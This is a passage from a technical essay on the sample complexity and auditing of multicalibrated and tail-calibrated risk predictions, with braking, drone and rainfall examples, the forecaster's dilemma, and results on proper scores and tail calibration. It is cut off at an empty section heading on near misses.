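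The bound does not apply if the number of regimes stays fixed while $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The cell-by-cell method from the previous section then takes about $2^k\varepsilon^{-2}$ cases for $k$ regimes. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is fewer than the general method's $\varepsilon^{-3}$ for up to six regimes, again ignoring constants. With 20 regimes it takes about $10^{10}$ cases, ten thousand times as many as the general method.

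### Deterministic predictions and weaker requirements

The methods that first reached $\varepsilon^{-3}$ produce randomised predictors, which draw a fresh prediction each time. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, object that randomisation complicates auditing, reproducibility and decisions, and that two identical individuals can receive different predictions. A planner using such a predictor could likewise accept a braking manoeuvre and then reject it a second later in the same state.

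Fixing a predictor's random choice for each state in advance works if no state is common, but it can fail if states recur. In an example from Noarov and Roth, two states are equally common, and harm never occurs in the first and always occurs in the second. In the first state, the predictor gives 1/3 with probability 2/3, and 2/3 otherwise. In the second, it does the reverse. Its calibration error is zero, because harm occurs in one third of the cases where it predicts 1/3 and in two thirds of the cases where it predicts 2/3. But if the predictor must always give the same one of these two numbers in a given state, its error is at least 1/6.

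Their method therefore computes a confidence interval for the risk in each recorded state and restricts the random predictions to values near that interval. Frequent states get narrow intervals, so little randomness is left there, and the method can fix the remaining choices without much effect. The result is a deterministic predictor that needs about

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{3}}+\frac{\log|\mathcal{G}|}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

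cases, where $|\mathcal{G}|$ is the number of regimes. The best earlier rate for deterministic predictors was about $\varepsilon^{-6}$. The formula also shows that adding regimes costs little. For the 3.7 million conjunctions of four attributes from the previous section, the logarithm is about 15, so at $\varepsilon=0.01$ the second term adds 150,000 cases to the first term's million.

A developer needs less data if the model does not have to be calibrated within each regime. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) studies models that need only be multiaccurate on every regime and marginally calibrated overall. Ignoring terms for the size of the family, this takes about $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ cases with randomised predictions and $\varepsilon^{-8/3}$ with deterministic ones. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is about 100,000 and 215,000 cases respectively.

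In the braking example, meeting this requirement exactly already forces the predictions to equal the true rates. If icy and dry cases shared a prediction, marginal calibration would make it too low for the icy ones. No other level set could offset that error, so the average prediction on ice would be too low. Icy days and icy nights cannot share a prediction either, because the average prediction at night would then be too low. Adding marginal calibration therefore removes the error on icy nights that multiaccuracy alone allowed in this example.

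### Families too large to list

The rates so far assume that the learner can go through the regimes one by one, or through a finite set that approximates them. For larger families, many learning methods use an optimisation oracle, a procedure that takes a list of cases with positive and negative weights and returns the regime whose cases have the largest total weight. Okoroafor proves that a learner with such an oracle needs about $d/\varepsilon^3$ cases, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the family, and only polynomially many calls to the oracle. Earlier oracle-based methods needed about $\varepsilon^{-7}$ cases or more.

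A learner that can list the family needs only about $\varepsilon^{-3}+d\varepsilon^{-2}$. For regimes defined by a threshold on a weighted sum of ten readings, which have VC dimension $d=11$, and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the two figures are 11 million and 1.1 million. Okoroafor also proves that the extra requirement is unavoidable when $d$ is at least about $1/\varepsilon$. In this example $1/\varepsilon$ is 100, so it may be avoidable.

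The proof places a few informative regimes among a huge number of random ones. An informative regime would show where the risk is slightly above average and where it is slightly below. But whatever weights the learner submits, some random regime scores at least as well as the informative ones, so the oracle returns that one. The learner therefore has to find the pattern from outcomes alone, which takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ cases in each of about $d/\varepsilon$ states.

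### Predicting more than one number

Some safety claims concern the severity of an accident as well as its probability. A planner might use the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in, for example, the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. This average depends on the loss at which the worst 5 per cent begins, which is a quantile, so a model has to predict both the quantile and the average. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, show that multicalibrating $k$ linked quantities of this kind takes about $\varepsilon^{-(k+2)}$ cases for $k\ge 2$. The level sets form a $k$-dimensional grid of about $(1/\varepsilon)^k$ cells, and each cell needs about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ cases. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is $10^8$ cases for a quantile and its conditional value at risk, and $10^{10}$ for mean, variance and skewness.

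A model cannot always predict fewer quantities, because calibrating one may require predicting another. In an example from the same paper, two states are equally common, and the outcome is always 1 in the first and always 2 in the second. The variance is zero within each state but 1/4 over both together. A model that predicts only the variance must predict zero in both states to be right on each, but 1/4 to be right overall. If it also predicts the mean, its predictions for the two states differ and the conflict disappears. A developer who can state the safety claim as a yes-or-no event, such as "the loss exceeds a fixed limit", avoids both the conflict and the larger exponent.

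### The cost of small regimes

The theorems bound mass-weighted error, so the developer must set $\varepsilon=\gamma\eta$ to guarantee an error of at most $\eta$ within a regime of mass $\gamma$.

Suppose that braking downhill on ice has a mass of 0.001 and the developer will accept a within-regime error of 0.05. Then $\varepsilon=5\times10^{-5}$, and $\varepsilon^{-3}$ is $8\times10^{12}$. A fleet that recorded a billion braking situations a day would need about 22 years to collect that many.

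Measuring the same regime directly takes much less data. With $n$ cases from the regime, the 95 per cent margin of error for a frequency is at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a margin of 0.05 takes about 400 cases. If the developer draws cases at random from all driving, getting 400 from the regime takes about 400,000 draws, and the same fleet would record that many cases in under a minute.

The direct measurement only compares one average prediction with one frequency, in a single regime that the developer has named. The learning rate is for the larger task of checking each predicted value separately and correcting the model, for every regime in the worst possible family.

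Most of the difference comes from applying the same mass-weighted tolerance to every regime, whatever its size. The developer could instead treat the downhill icy cases as a separate population and learn a model that is multicalibrated only there, with a tolerance of 0.05. This would take about $0.05^{-3}=8{,}000$ cases from the regime, or 8 million random ones, a millionth of the earlier figure. The general guarantee needs so many more cases because it also limits the calibration error over all driving to 0.00005, which the developer may not need.

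Some guarantees also don't take advantage of a regime's rarity. The auditing procedure in *Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) guarantees, with high probability, that any regime it reports has a gap of at least $\alpha/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the regime's mass. For a gap of 0.05 and a mass of 0.001, its sample-size condition requires almost four billion cases, even for a single regime. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues start from a simple bound proportional to $1/(\alpha\gamma)^6$, where $\alpha$ is now the gap itself, and then improve it. The starting expression is $6\times10^{25}$ for the same gap and mass. These figures come from proofs and aren't estimates of how much data a practical method needs.

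A margin of 0.05 is also too wide for rarer harms. If the true rate in the regime is about 0.01, a developer needs about 1,500 cases from the regime, or 1.5 million random ones, to estimate it to within 0.005.

### Checking one named regime

If a developer names a regime in advance, they can check its rate of harm with a standard method, the exact binomial interval. The interval's lower end is the rate at which a count as high as the one observed, or higher, would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, and its upper end is the same for a count as low or lower. The interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.23 for 208 violations in 1,000 icy cases, and from 0.025 to 0.56 for two violations in ten. Even the second interval excludes the braking model's prediction of 0.01, although it gives little idea of the true rate.

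When no harm has occurred, only the upper limit matters. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If no harm occurs in $n$ cases, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of harm is about $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. Showing that the rate in a regime is below $10^{-4}$ therefore takes about 30,000 harm-free cases from that regime. If the regime has a probability of 0.001, collecting them takes about 30 million random cases. Similarly, a million miles without an intervention support an upper bound of about three interventions per million miles, not one.

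A safe system can easily fail such a test. If the true rate is half the limit, or $5\times10^{-5}$, the chance of seeing no harm in 30,000 cases is 22 per cent. After one harm, the upper bound rises to about $4.7/n$, so the developer would need about 47,000 cases to show that the rate is below the limit. A developer who may extend the test after a failure must allow for that when designing it, because the 95 per cent figure assumes that the number of cases was fixed before the test began.

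The calculation also assumes that cases are independent. A car that records its state ten times a second produces 30,000 readings in 50 minutes, but all of them could come from the same road, tyres and weather. Counting journeys or separate braking manoeuvres instead of readings gives a more realistic sample size.

### Targeted collection and importance sampling

A developer can collect 400 relevant cases by driving on an icy test track, rather than waiting for them to turn up at random among 400,000. The rate measured on the track is valid for public roads if the track and the roads have the same mix of cases within the regime and the same risk in each recorded state.

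Importance sampling can correct a different mix. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a state in deployment and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. If each test case gets the weight $w(x)=p(x)/q(x)$, the weighted average of the outcomes estimates the rate in deployment, because

$$\mathbb{E}_q[w(x)\,Y]=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f^*(x)=\mathbb{E}_p[Y].$$

For example, suppose 80 per cent of icy braking on public roads happens at low speed, with a risk of 0.11, and 20 per cent at high speed, with a risk of 0.6. The overall rate is then 0.208. A track test with equal numbers of runs at the two speeds would give a rate of 0.355. Weighting the slow runs by 1.6 and the fast ones by 0.4 corrects the estimate to 0.208.

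The method needs a correct $p(x)$, which the developer usually has to estimate from ordinary driving records. It also cannot correct for anything that $x$ leaves out. If test drivers brake earlier than the public because they expect ice, and the log doesn't record this, the weighted rate will still be too low. Large weights can also let a few cases dominate the average, which makes the effective sample much smaller than the number of cases.

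In simulation, importance sampling can make very rare events measurable. Suppose harm occurs when a standard normal disturbance, such as a gust of wind, exceeds 4.75, and that the probability of this is about one in a million. Estimating that probability to within 10 per cent by ordinary simulation takes about 380 million runs. If the developer draws the disturbance from a normal distribution centred on 4.75 and reweights the results, about 2,000 runs are enough.

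The test distribution must also cover every way in which harm can occur. If a gust of the same strength from the opposite side were equally dangerous, the 2,000 runs would give half the true probability, because the shifted distribution almost never produces such a gust. The margin of error would look just as small. Simulation inside a world model also estimates only the probability that the model assigns to harm, so checking whether that probability is right still requires real outcomes.

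### Computing the error over a rich family

An auditor who receives a finished model may want to know its multicalibration error over a whole family. This is easy if the family is a list of 1,000 regimes and the model makes 100 different predictions, because the auditor has only 100,000 gaps to compute. It becomes difficult when the family is too large to list and the auditor can only use an optimisation oracle.

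The ordinary error uses one regime for all level sets and adds the absolute gaps. An absolute gap is the larger of the gap and its negative, so the sum equals the largest total possible when choosing a plus or minus sign for each prediction. Once the signs are fixed, a single call to the oracle finds the best regime. But $m$ predictions allow $2^m$ sign patterns, about a million for 20 predictions and $10^{30}$ for 100.

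Okoroafor proves that even approximating the error to within a small constant factor is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in general unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. This holds even for families in which the oracle is fast. The proof uses MAX-CUT, a known hard problem in which the task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Each point becomes a predicted value, and its sign determines its group. The best regime then collects the links between the groups, so anyone who could compute the error could solve MAX-CUT.

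Learning can be feasible for the same family because the learner chooses its own model. Okoroafor's algorithm checks fewer than about $4m$ fixed sign patterns instead of all $2^m$. This can understate the error by a factor of up to about $\sqrt m$, or about ten for a model with 100 predictions. The learner can compensate by making the checked errors smaller. An auditor can't change the model, so an audit that uses the same patterns may underestimate the error by that factor.

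The swap error, which allows a different regime for each prediction, is easier to compute. Each level set can be handled separately, using two calls to the oracle to find the regimes with the largest positive and negative gaps there. A model with 100 predictions therefore needs 200 calls. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so if it is small, the ordinary error is small too. But the ordinary error can still be small when the swap error is large, because the swap error can be $m$ times as large.

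However, estimating the swap error to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $md/\varepsilon^2$ cases, while the ordinary error takes only about $(m+d)/\varepsilon^2$. With $m=100$, $d=11$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is 11 million cases instead of 1.1 million.

### Errors that no sample can measure

All these sample sizes grow with the number of different predictions. If a model can output any number between 0 and 1, no finite sample can estimate even the expected calibration error over all cases. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* that this is because the error allows a separate sign for every possible prediction, and the class of such sign functions has infinite VC dimension. An audit can efficiently estimate two restricted versions of the error. One considers only gaps over intervals of predictions, and the other weights the gaps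 by a function that changes gradually with the prediction. A developer can also round the model's output to, for example, 100 values and audit the rounded model.

Another natural measure is the distance from the model to the nearest perfectly multicalibrated one, which is the least its predictions would have to change. Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, prove that this distance cannot in general be estimated from finite samples.

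A model's distance from the nearest perfectly multicalibrated model can be hard to estimate, because a tiny change in one state's risk can change it greatly. Suppose there are three equally common states, with risks of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2, and two regimes, one containing the first two states and the other the last two. A model that predicts 0.5 everywhere is perfectly multicalibrated, since the average risk in each regime is 0.5, so its distance is zero. If the third state's risk rises to 0.2001, the two regimes' averages differ and only the true risks are perfectly multicalibrated, so the distance jumps to about 0.3. To tell the two cases apart, an auditor would have to detect a difference of 0.0001 in one state's risk, and the same jump would occur with an even smaller difference. The mass-weighted error changes by only about 0.00003, so it is much easier to estimate, but it doesn't measure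 how far the model is from a perfectly multicalibrated one.

Derhake and colleagues also consider a simpler measure. For each regime, they find the distance to the nearest model that is calibrated there and weight it by the regime's mass. The measure is the largest of these weighted distances. They include the weight because otherwise a regime too rare to appear in any realistic sample could determine the whole measure. But an algorithm that reduces this measure in small steps can get stuck. Derhake and colleagues construct a model with a small error that no small change can reduce, although a large change would.

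They solve this by smoothing the distance to the nearest multicalibrated model, accounting for small changes in the true risks. The smoothed measure no longer jumps, and an auditor can estimate it from finite samples. They show that it is equivalent to the distance to the nearest model that is also calibrated on the intersections of the regimes. In the example, the second state is the intersection of the two regimes, and the constant prediction of 0.5 is wrong there by 0.3 in both worlds. An auditor who cares about icy nights would also want the measure to count this error, even if the family lists only ice and night.

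### Searching and testing on the same data

Two violations in ten cases are strong evidence against a predicted rate of 0.01 if the developer chose the regime beforehand. If the true rate were 0.01, two or more violations would occur only 0.4 per cent of the time. But if the developer searched 1,000 regimes of ten cases each, all with a true rate of 0.01, about four would contain two or more violations by chance. The regimes with the highest observed violation rates in a search therefore usually have lower true rates than those observed.

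Correcting the model on the same data can instead hide real errors. If the developer changes the prediction for those ten cases to 0.2, a second check on the same log would find no error, whatever the true rate is. Repeating this over many regimes can produce a model with almost no measured multicalibration error but a large true one.

The simplest remedy is to hold out some data. The developer searches one part of the log, writes down the suspicious regimes and tests only those on the other part. If the developer uses the results to change the model, the same held-out data no longer provide a valid test of it, because they have become part of the search.

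A second remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter. If the probability of a false alarm in each of $k$ tests is at most $0.05/k$, the probability of at least one false alarm is at most 0.05, even when the regimes overlap. The amount of data required grows slowly with $k$, as these figures for a margin of error of 0.05 show.

| Regimes tested | Cases needed in each regime |
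|---|---|
| 1 | 400 |
| 5 | 660 |
| 1,000 | 1,650 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000 |

A developer who searches a million regimes on one half of the log and then tests five on the other half needs 660 held-out cases in each of the five. Testing all million directly would require 3,000 cases in each, which many regimes won't have. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) describes confidence intervals that hold simultaneously for all combinations of regime and predicted value. If all the intervals lie within the tolerance, the auditor can certify the model as multicalibrated. The formal definition of multicalibration exempts regimes below a minimum size. The auditor can still compute intervals for these smaller regimes, but they will be wider.

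Choosing among models raises the same issue. *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (2020) determines how many cases are needed for the measured error to be close to the true error for every model in a class at once. With that many cases, a developer can safely pick the model with the lowest measured error. The proof requires enough cases in every combination of regime and prediction interval that is large enough to matter. The measurements are then reliable, but every model in the class could still have a large error, as *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* points out.

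The correction algorithm of the previous section also chooses each test after seeing earlier results. It could use fresh data for every step, but that would require a lot of data, since it might take thousands of steps. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use methods from differential privacy to reuse one sample instead. These methods add a little noise to each result, so that no result depends much on any single case. The later tests then can't depend much on any single case either, and averages in the sample stay close to the true ones. In the version that checks guesses, a confirmed guess reveals very little about the data, so how long the sample can be reused depends mainly on the number of wrong guesses.

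Auditors also often work in stages, collecting more cases where a problem seems likely. Ordinary tests don't allow for this. An auditor who applies a 5 per cent test at five equally spaced points during data collection, and stops at the first positive result, raises a false alarm about 14 per cent of the time. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops tests that remain valid when the auditor decides during the audit which cases to collect and when to stop. The null hypothesis is that the model performs well enough on every subgroup above a minimum prevalence. To reject it, the auditor doesn't have to identify the worst subgroup.

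A common way to construct such a test is as a series of bets. To test whether the violation rate on ice is at most 0.01, the auditor starts with one unit of money and multiplies it by 10 after each violation and by 0.909 after each case without one. If the rate is 0.01 or less, the expected amount never grows, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent, whenever the auditor stops. Two violations in ten cases bring it to about 47, enough to reject the prediction of 0.01 for a single named regime. With 1,000 regimes and a starting stake of one unit on each, the total must reach 20,000, so the same ten cases are no longer enough.

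## Why a regime must be defined before the outcome is known

After an accident, people naturally ask what probability the model gave it. A developer might turn this question into a test by collecting all the cases that ended in harm and checking whether the predictions for them were high. But even a perfect model fails this test. Suppose a model predicts the true rates in the two-regime braking example, 0.008 on dry road and 0.208 on ice. Its average prediction for the 1,000 violations is

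$$\frac{99{,}000\times0.008^2+1{,}000\times0.208^2}{1{,}000}\approx 0.05.$$

All of these violations happened, yet the model assigned them an average probability of 5 per cent. No model can predict better with the same information, but on this test a model that predicts 50 per cent for every braking manoeuvre looks ten times better, and one that always predicts 100 per cent gets a perfect result.

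For any model that predicts $f^*$ exactly, the average prediction among harm cases is

$$\mathbb{E}[f^*\mid Y=1]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(f^*)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[f^*]}=\mathbb{E}[f^*]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f^*)}{\mathbb{E}[f^*]}.$$

In the braking example this is 0.01 + 0.000396/0.01 = 0.0496. It equals 1 only if $f^*$ is 0 or 1 in almost every state, so that the state determines whether harm occurs. Low predictions before accidents can therefore mean that the model was wrong or that the accidents were hard to foresee, and we cannot tell which from the harm cases alone.

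### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how this kind of test rewards exaggeration. In its simulation, each outcome is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance 2/3, and $\mu$ varies so that the outcomes overall follow a standard normal distribution. The perfect forecaster knows $\mu$ and predicts it. The unconditional forecaster always predicts zero, the overall average. The extremist knows $\mu$ but always adds 2.5 to it. The table gives their mean squared errors over 10,000 cases, and over only those where the outcome exceeded 1.64, about the top 5 per cent.

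| Forecaster | Prediction | Error, all cases | Error, top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | $\mu$ | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | $\mu+2.5$ | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall, but the best on extreme outcomes. An outcome in the top 5 per cent has usually landed well above its own mean by chance, so even the best possible prediction is too low, and the extremist's large upward bias offsets this error. Lerch and colleagues find the same reversal when the forecasters give full probability distributions. The reversal disappears when $\mu$ determines the outcome almost completely, so the problem is worst for events that are hard to predict.

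The dilemma also appears in real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, a model whose coefficients and volatility change over time did best. Over only the roughly 10 per cent of quarters with the weakest growth, a simpler model with constant volatility did better. When only the highest inflation values were kept, all four models appeared to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense.

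Human forecasters can also be judged only by the cases that ended in disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter because they had not warned the public of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists won their appeal in the Supreme Court in 2015. A fair assessment of a forecaster has to include the times when similar signs were not followed by an earthquake.

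A milder version of the same mistake is to keep all the cases but give more weight to those that ended in harm. Lerch and colleagues cite a proof that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper, so that the true distribution no longer gets the best expected score. For a harm event with true probability $p$, if each harm case counts $k$ times, the prediction with the best expected score is

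$$q=\frac{kp}{kp+1-p}.$$

With $p=0.01$ and $k=100$, this is about 0.5. Engineers sometimes use such weights in training to give rare events more influence on the model. They must then invert the formula before using the model's outputs as probabilities.

### Two cities and their sunny days

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate the problem with groups that nobody could identify beforehand. An algorithm predicts the weather in two cities for ten winter days, a year in advance. It gives every day an 80 per cent chance of rain in city A and a 20 per cent chance in city B. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B, as predicted. But the mayor of city A complains that the forecast has hurt tourism, and that it gave her city's sunny days a much higher chance of rain than equally sunny days in city B.

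A year earlier, nothing distinguished the days in city A that would be sunny from those that would be rainy. The mayor is asking for what fairness researchers call balance, which requires that, among cases with the same outcome, both groups have the same average prediction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues cite proofs that, except in degenerate cases, no predictor can satisfy both balance and calibration.

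The braking model has the same imbalance. Among stops where nothing went wrong, the predicted risk was 0.208 on ice and 0.008 on dry road, a ratio of 26. A developer could remove this difference only by raising the predictions on dry road or lowering them on ice, and either change would make the predictions wrong.

### What an auditor may condition on

An auditor may select cases by their features or by the prediction they received, but not by the outcome alone. To see why, let $g(x)$ be 1 for the selected cases and 0 for the others. If the selection uses only what was known before the outcome, then

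$$\mathbb{E}[g(x)\,(Y-f^*(x))]=0,$$

because the average of $Y$ at each $x$ is $f^*(x)$. The true probabilities therefore pass the check, and any gap larger than chance is evidence against the model. Selecting by the prediction is also safe, since $f(x)$ depends only on $x$. But if the auditor selects the cases with $Y=1$, the expression becomes $\mathbb{E}[f^*(1-f^*)]$, which is 0.0095 in the braking example. The check then finds an error in the true probabilities themselves.

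An auditor can still learn from the harm cases by comparing them with the model's predictions for all cases. For the model that predicts 0.01 everywhere, 10 of the 1,000 expected violations are on ice, or 1 per cent. The actual share is 20.8 per cent. The model that predicts the true rates passes, because its expected number of violations on ice is 208. The comparison is valid because the expected numbers are calculated from all icy stops, including those that ended safely.

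### Scores that emphasise extreme outcomes

Many safety claims depend on the size of a quantity as well as on a yes-or-no event. Let $Z$ be a quantity whose large values are dangerous, such as the distance in metres by which a drone strays from its planned path, and let $F(z)$ be the forecast probability that $Z$ is at most $z$. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a standard proper score for such forecasts, adds up the squared errors of these probabilities over all values of $z$. Its threshold-weighted version includes a weight $w(z)$:

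$$\int w(z)\,\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{Z\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz.$$

Setting $w(z)$ to 1 above a high cutoff and 0 below it makes the score depend only on how well the forecast predicts large values. The weight applies to the thresholds $z$, not to the outcomes, so every case still counts and the score remains proper. For example, if the drone stays on its path, a forecast that gave a high chance of a large deviation gets a worse score. In the simulation of Lerch and colleagues, with the cutoff at 1.64, the perfect forecaster scores 0.018, the unconditional forecaster 0.019 and the extremist 0.575, where lower is better.

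These weighted scores can mislead when few cases exceed the threshold. If none do, the score depends only on the forecast, and the forecast that gives an extreme outcome the smallest probability scores best. Lerch and colleagues saw this effect in samples of 100 cases drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. As they raised the threshold, their tests increasingly favored a forecast with overly light tails over a better one. A developer who sets the threshold at an accident so severe that the log contains no example would therefore select the world model that gives such accidents the lowest probability. Lerch and colleagues also found that weighted scores generally offer little advantage over ordinary ones in detecting which of two forecasts is better.

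### Why a good score does not imply a good tail

The difficulty goes beyond small samples. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that for any proper score, some forecast with the wrong tail has an expected score as close as one likes to that of the true distribution. They mix a small share $\lambda$ of another distribution $H$ into the true distribution $G$. If $\bar S(A,B)$ is the expected score of forecast $A$ when outcomes follow $B$, then

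$$\bar S(\lambda H+(1-\lambda)G,\;G)-\bar S(G,G)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\bigl(\bar S(G,H)-\bar S(H,H)\bigr).$$

The right-hand side goes to zero as $\lambda$ does. But if $H$ has a heavier tail than $G$, $H$ dominates the mixture far enough out, however small its share. Under a strictly proper score, the true distribution still has the best expected score, but forecasts with the wrong tail can come arbitrarily close to it.

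The same can happen when the forecast's tail is too light, which is more dangerous. Suppose the drone's deviation usually follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 metre, but in one flight in 1,000, which nobody can identify beforehand, the mean is 10 metres. A model that ignores these flights and always forecasts the exponential distribution with a mean of 1 metre has an expected CRPS only 0.000004 worse than the true distribution's, which is about 0.5. Yet it understates the probability of a deviation above 20 metres, which is about 0.00014, by a factor of about 66,000.

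A developer can do better by deciding in advance which part of the tail matters. *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (2024) gives a score that is strictly proper for a chosen quantile and the distribution beyond it, meaning that only the true quantile and the true tail distribution minimise its expected value. But the expected score of a wrong forecast can still be only slightly higher, and *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that evaluating rare events can take large samples even with a suitable score.

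### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail directly. Exceeding a high threshold $t$ by more than $x$ involves first exceeding $t$ and then going a further distance $x$:

$$\Pr[Z>t+x]=\Pr[Z>t]\;\Pr[Z>t+x\mid Z>t].$$

They test each factor separately. The occurrence ratio compares how often outcomes exceed the threshold with how often the forecasts said they would:

$$\frac{\Pr[Z>t]}{\mathbb{E}[1-F(t)]}.$$

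About 41 in 100,000 drone flights exceed the 10-metre threshold, while the model predicts between four and five. The actual number is about nine times the prediction, so this check reveals an error that barely affects the CRPS.

The severity ratio concerns only the cases above the threshold. For each of them, the auditor computes

$$U_t=\frac{F(Z)-F(t)}{1-F(t)},$$

which is the PIT value of the outcome under the forecast for deviations above $t$. Suppose the forecast gives a 2 per cent chance of exceeding 10 metres and a 0.5 per cent chance of exceeding 15. If the drone strays by 15 metres, $U_t$ is (0.995 − 0.98)/0.02 = 0.75. The severity ratio is the share of exceedances with $U_t\le u$, and it should equal $u$ for every $u$ between 0 and 1. A forecast is tail calibrated, in the version that averages over all cases, if the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the severity ratio approaches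 $u$ as $t$ rises towards the largest possible outcome.

The severity check selects cases by their outcome, but it also conditions the forecast on the same event. It compares each deviation above 10 metres with the forecast distribution for deviations above 10 metres, so a forecast that matches the true distribution passes the check.

Neither ratio is sufficient alone. A forecast that makes every large deviation 100 times too unlikely can still have the right relative probabilities above the threshold, and so pass the severity check. Allen and colleagues describe a "misinformed forecaster" that fails in the opposite way. In the drone example, the wind on each day sets a rate $\Delta$, and the deviation is exponential with mean $1/\Delta$. The forecaster applies this rule but takes the rate from an unrelated day. Its forecasts have the same distribution as the correct ones but are attached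 to the wrong days, so its average probability of exceeding any threshold is exactly right.

Its severity forecasts fail because large deviations tend to happen on windy days, when $\Delta$ is small, and the forecaster doesn't know which days are windy. If $\Delta$ follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/4, the drone strays by more than 10 metres on about 0.7 per cent of days. On those days it exceeds the threshold by an average of 4.7 metres, but the forecasts imply only 1.3 metres. As the threshold rises, the values of $U_t$ all move towards 1.

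A forecast that is tail calibrated on average can still fail the ordinary PIT check, and it can also fail tail calibration within regimes. For example, a forecaster who ignores the wind and always issues the overall distribution of deviations is tail calibrated over all days, but underestimates the tail on windy days and overestimates it on calm ones. Allen and colleagues therefore recommend sorting the cases into bins by the available information, so that each bin is a regime, and computing the ratios in each bin.

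### Rain in Europe

Allen and colleagues applied these checks to 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts from 2017 and 2018 for 112 stations in central Europe. They compared four methods. The first was the raw output of the European weather centre's simulator, which gives 51 possible rainfall amounts for each day. The second smoothed those 51 values into a continuous distribution. The other two also corrected the simulator's systematic errors using 20 years of past forecasts, one with a logistic distribution and one with a generalised extreme value distribution, which has a heavier tail.

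The raw forecasts had too little spread and predicted too much rain on average. They were also badly miscalibrated in the tail, and more so at higher thresholds. This is partly inevitable, because 51 simulations assign zero probability to any amount of rain that none of them reaches. Smoothing improved calibration in the tail but worsened it overall.

The comparison between the two corrected methods matters most for safety. Both were well calibrated by the ordinary check, and the logistic method's CRPS was about 1 per cent better, so a developer using the standard tools would have chosen it. But its tail was far too light, and it clearly failed both tail tests at 10 and 15 millimetres, roughly the 99th and 99.5th percentiles of rainfall.

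Allen and colleagues judge the extreme value method to be tail calibrated, although its test results were mixed. At thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 millimetres, its p-values were 0.00, 0.01 and 0.83 for severity, and 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04 for occurrence. The tests assume that cases are independent, but a single storm can bring heavy rain to many stations on the same day, so the p-values may overstate the evidence against the method. The tests are also easier to pass at the higher thresholds because fewer cases remain.

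### Training a model for its tail

A developer who can measure tail calibration can also train a model to improve it. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, using three-day forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations. They used a simple linear method, a neural network that outputs the parameters of a distribution, and a generative network that outputs samples. After ordinary training with the CRPS, all three were reasonably well calibrated overall but generally unreliable above 12.5 metres per second, about the 97.5th percentile.

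One study trained each type of network 100 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The resulting networks had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, but their tail calibration varied widely, from fairly reliable for high winds to badly wrong. A developer who trains one network and checks only its average score therefore cannot know whether it is reliable for high winds.

Wessel and colleagues then added a second term to the training objective, either a direct penalty for tail miscalibration or the threshold-weighted CRPS. The table shows the percentage improvement over ordinary training on new data, for one strength of the added term. Negative numbers mean the forecasts got worse.

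| Model | Added term | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail penalty | 65 | −187 | −4.8 |
| Linear | Weighted score | 45 | −14 | −0.1 |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | 2 | −16 | −0.1 |
| Neural network | Weighted score | 49 | 10 | −0.1 |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | 57 | −42 | −1.0 |
| Generative network | Weighted score | 49 | 1 | −0.2 |

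The figure of −187 per cent is so large because the linear model's overall calibration error was small to begin with. In absolute terms, its tail calibration improved by more than its overall calibration deteriorated. Compared with the direct penalty, the weighted score worsened overall calibration much less in all three models and gave the neural network far better tail calibration.

This trade-off arises because the linear model and the neural network can only produce truncated normal distributions, whose tails are light, so fitting the tail better makes them fit common winds worse. The true distribution has no tail miscalibration, so a model that could represent it would, with enough data, avoid the trade-off. Wessel and colleagues also tried penalising miscalibrated severity but not miscalibrated occurrence. The severity forecasts improved, but every other measure became much worse, much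 as the forecaster's dilemma would suggest.

### Near misses, incident reports and accident investigations

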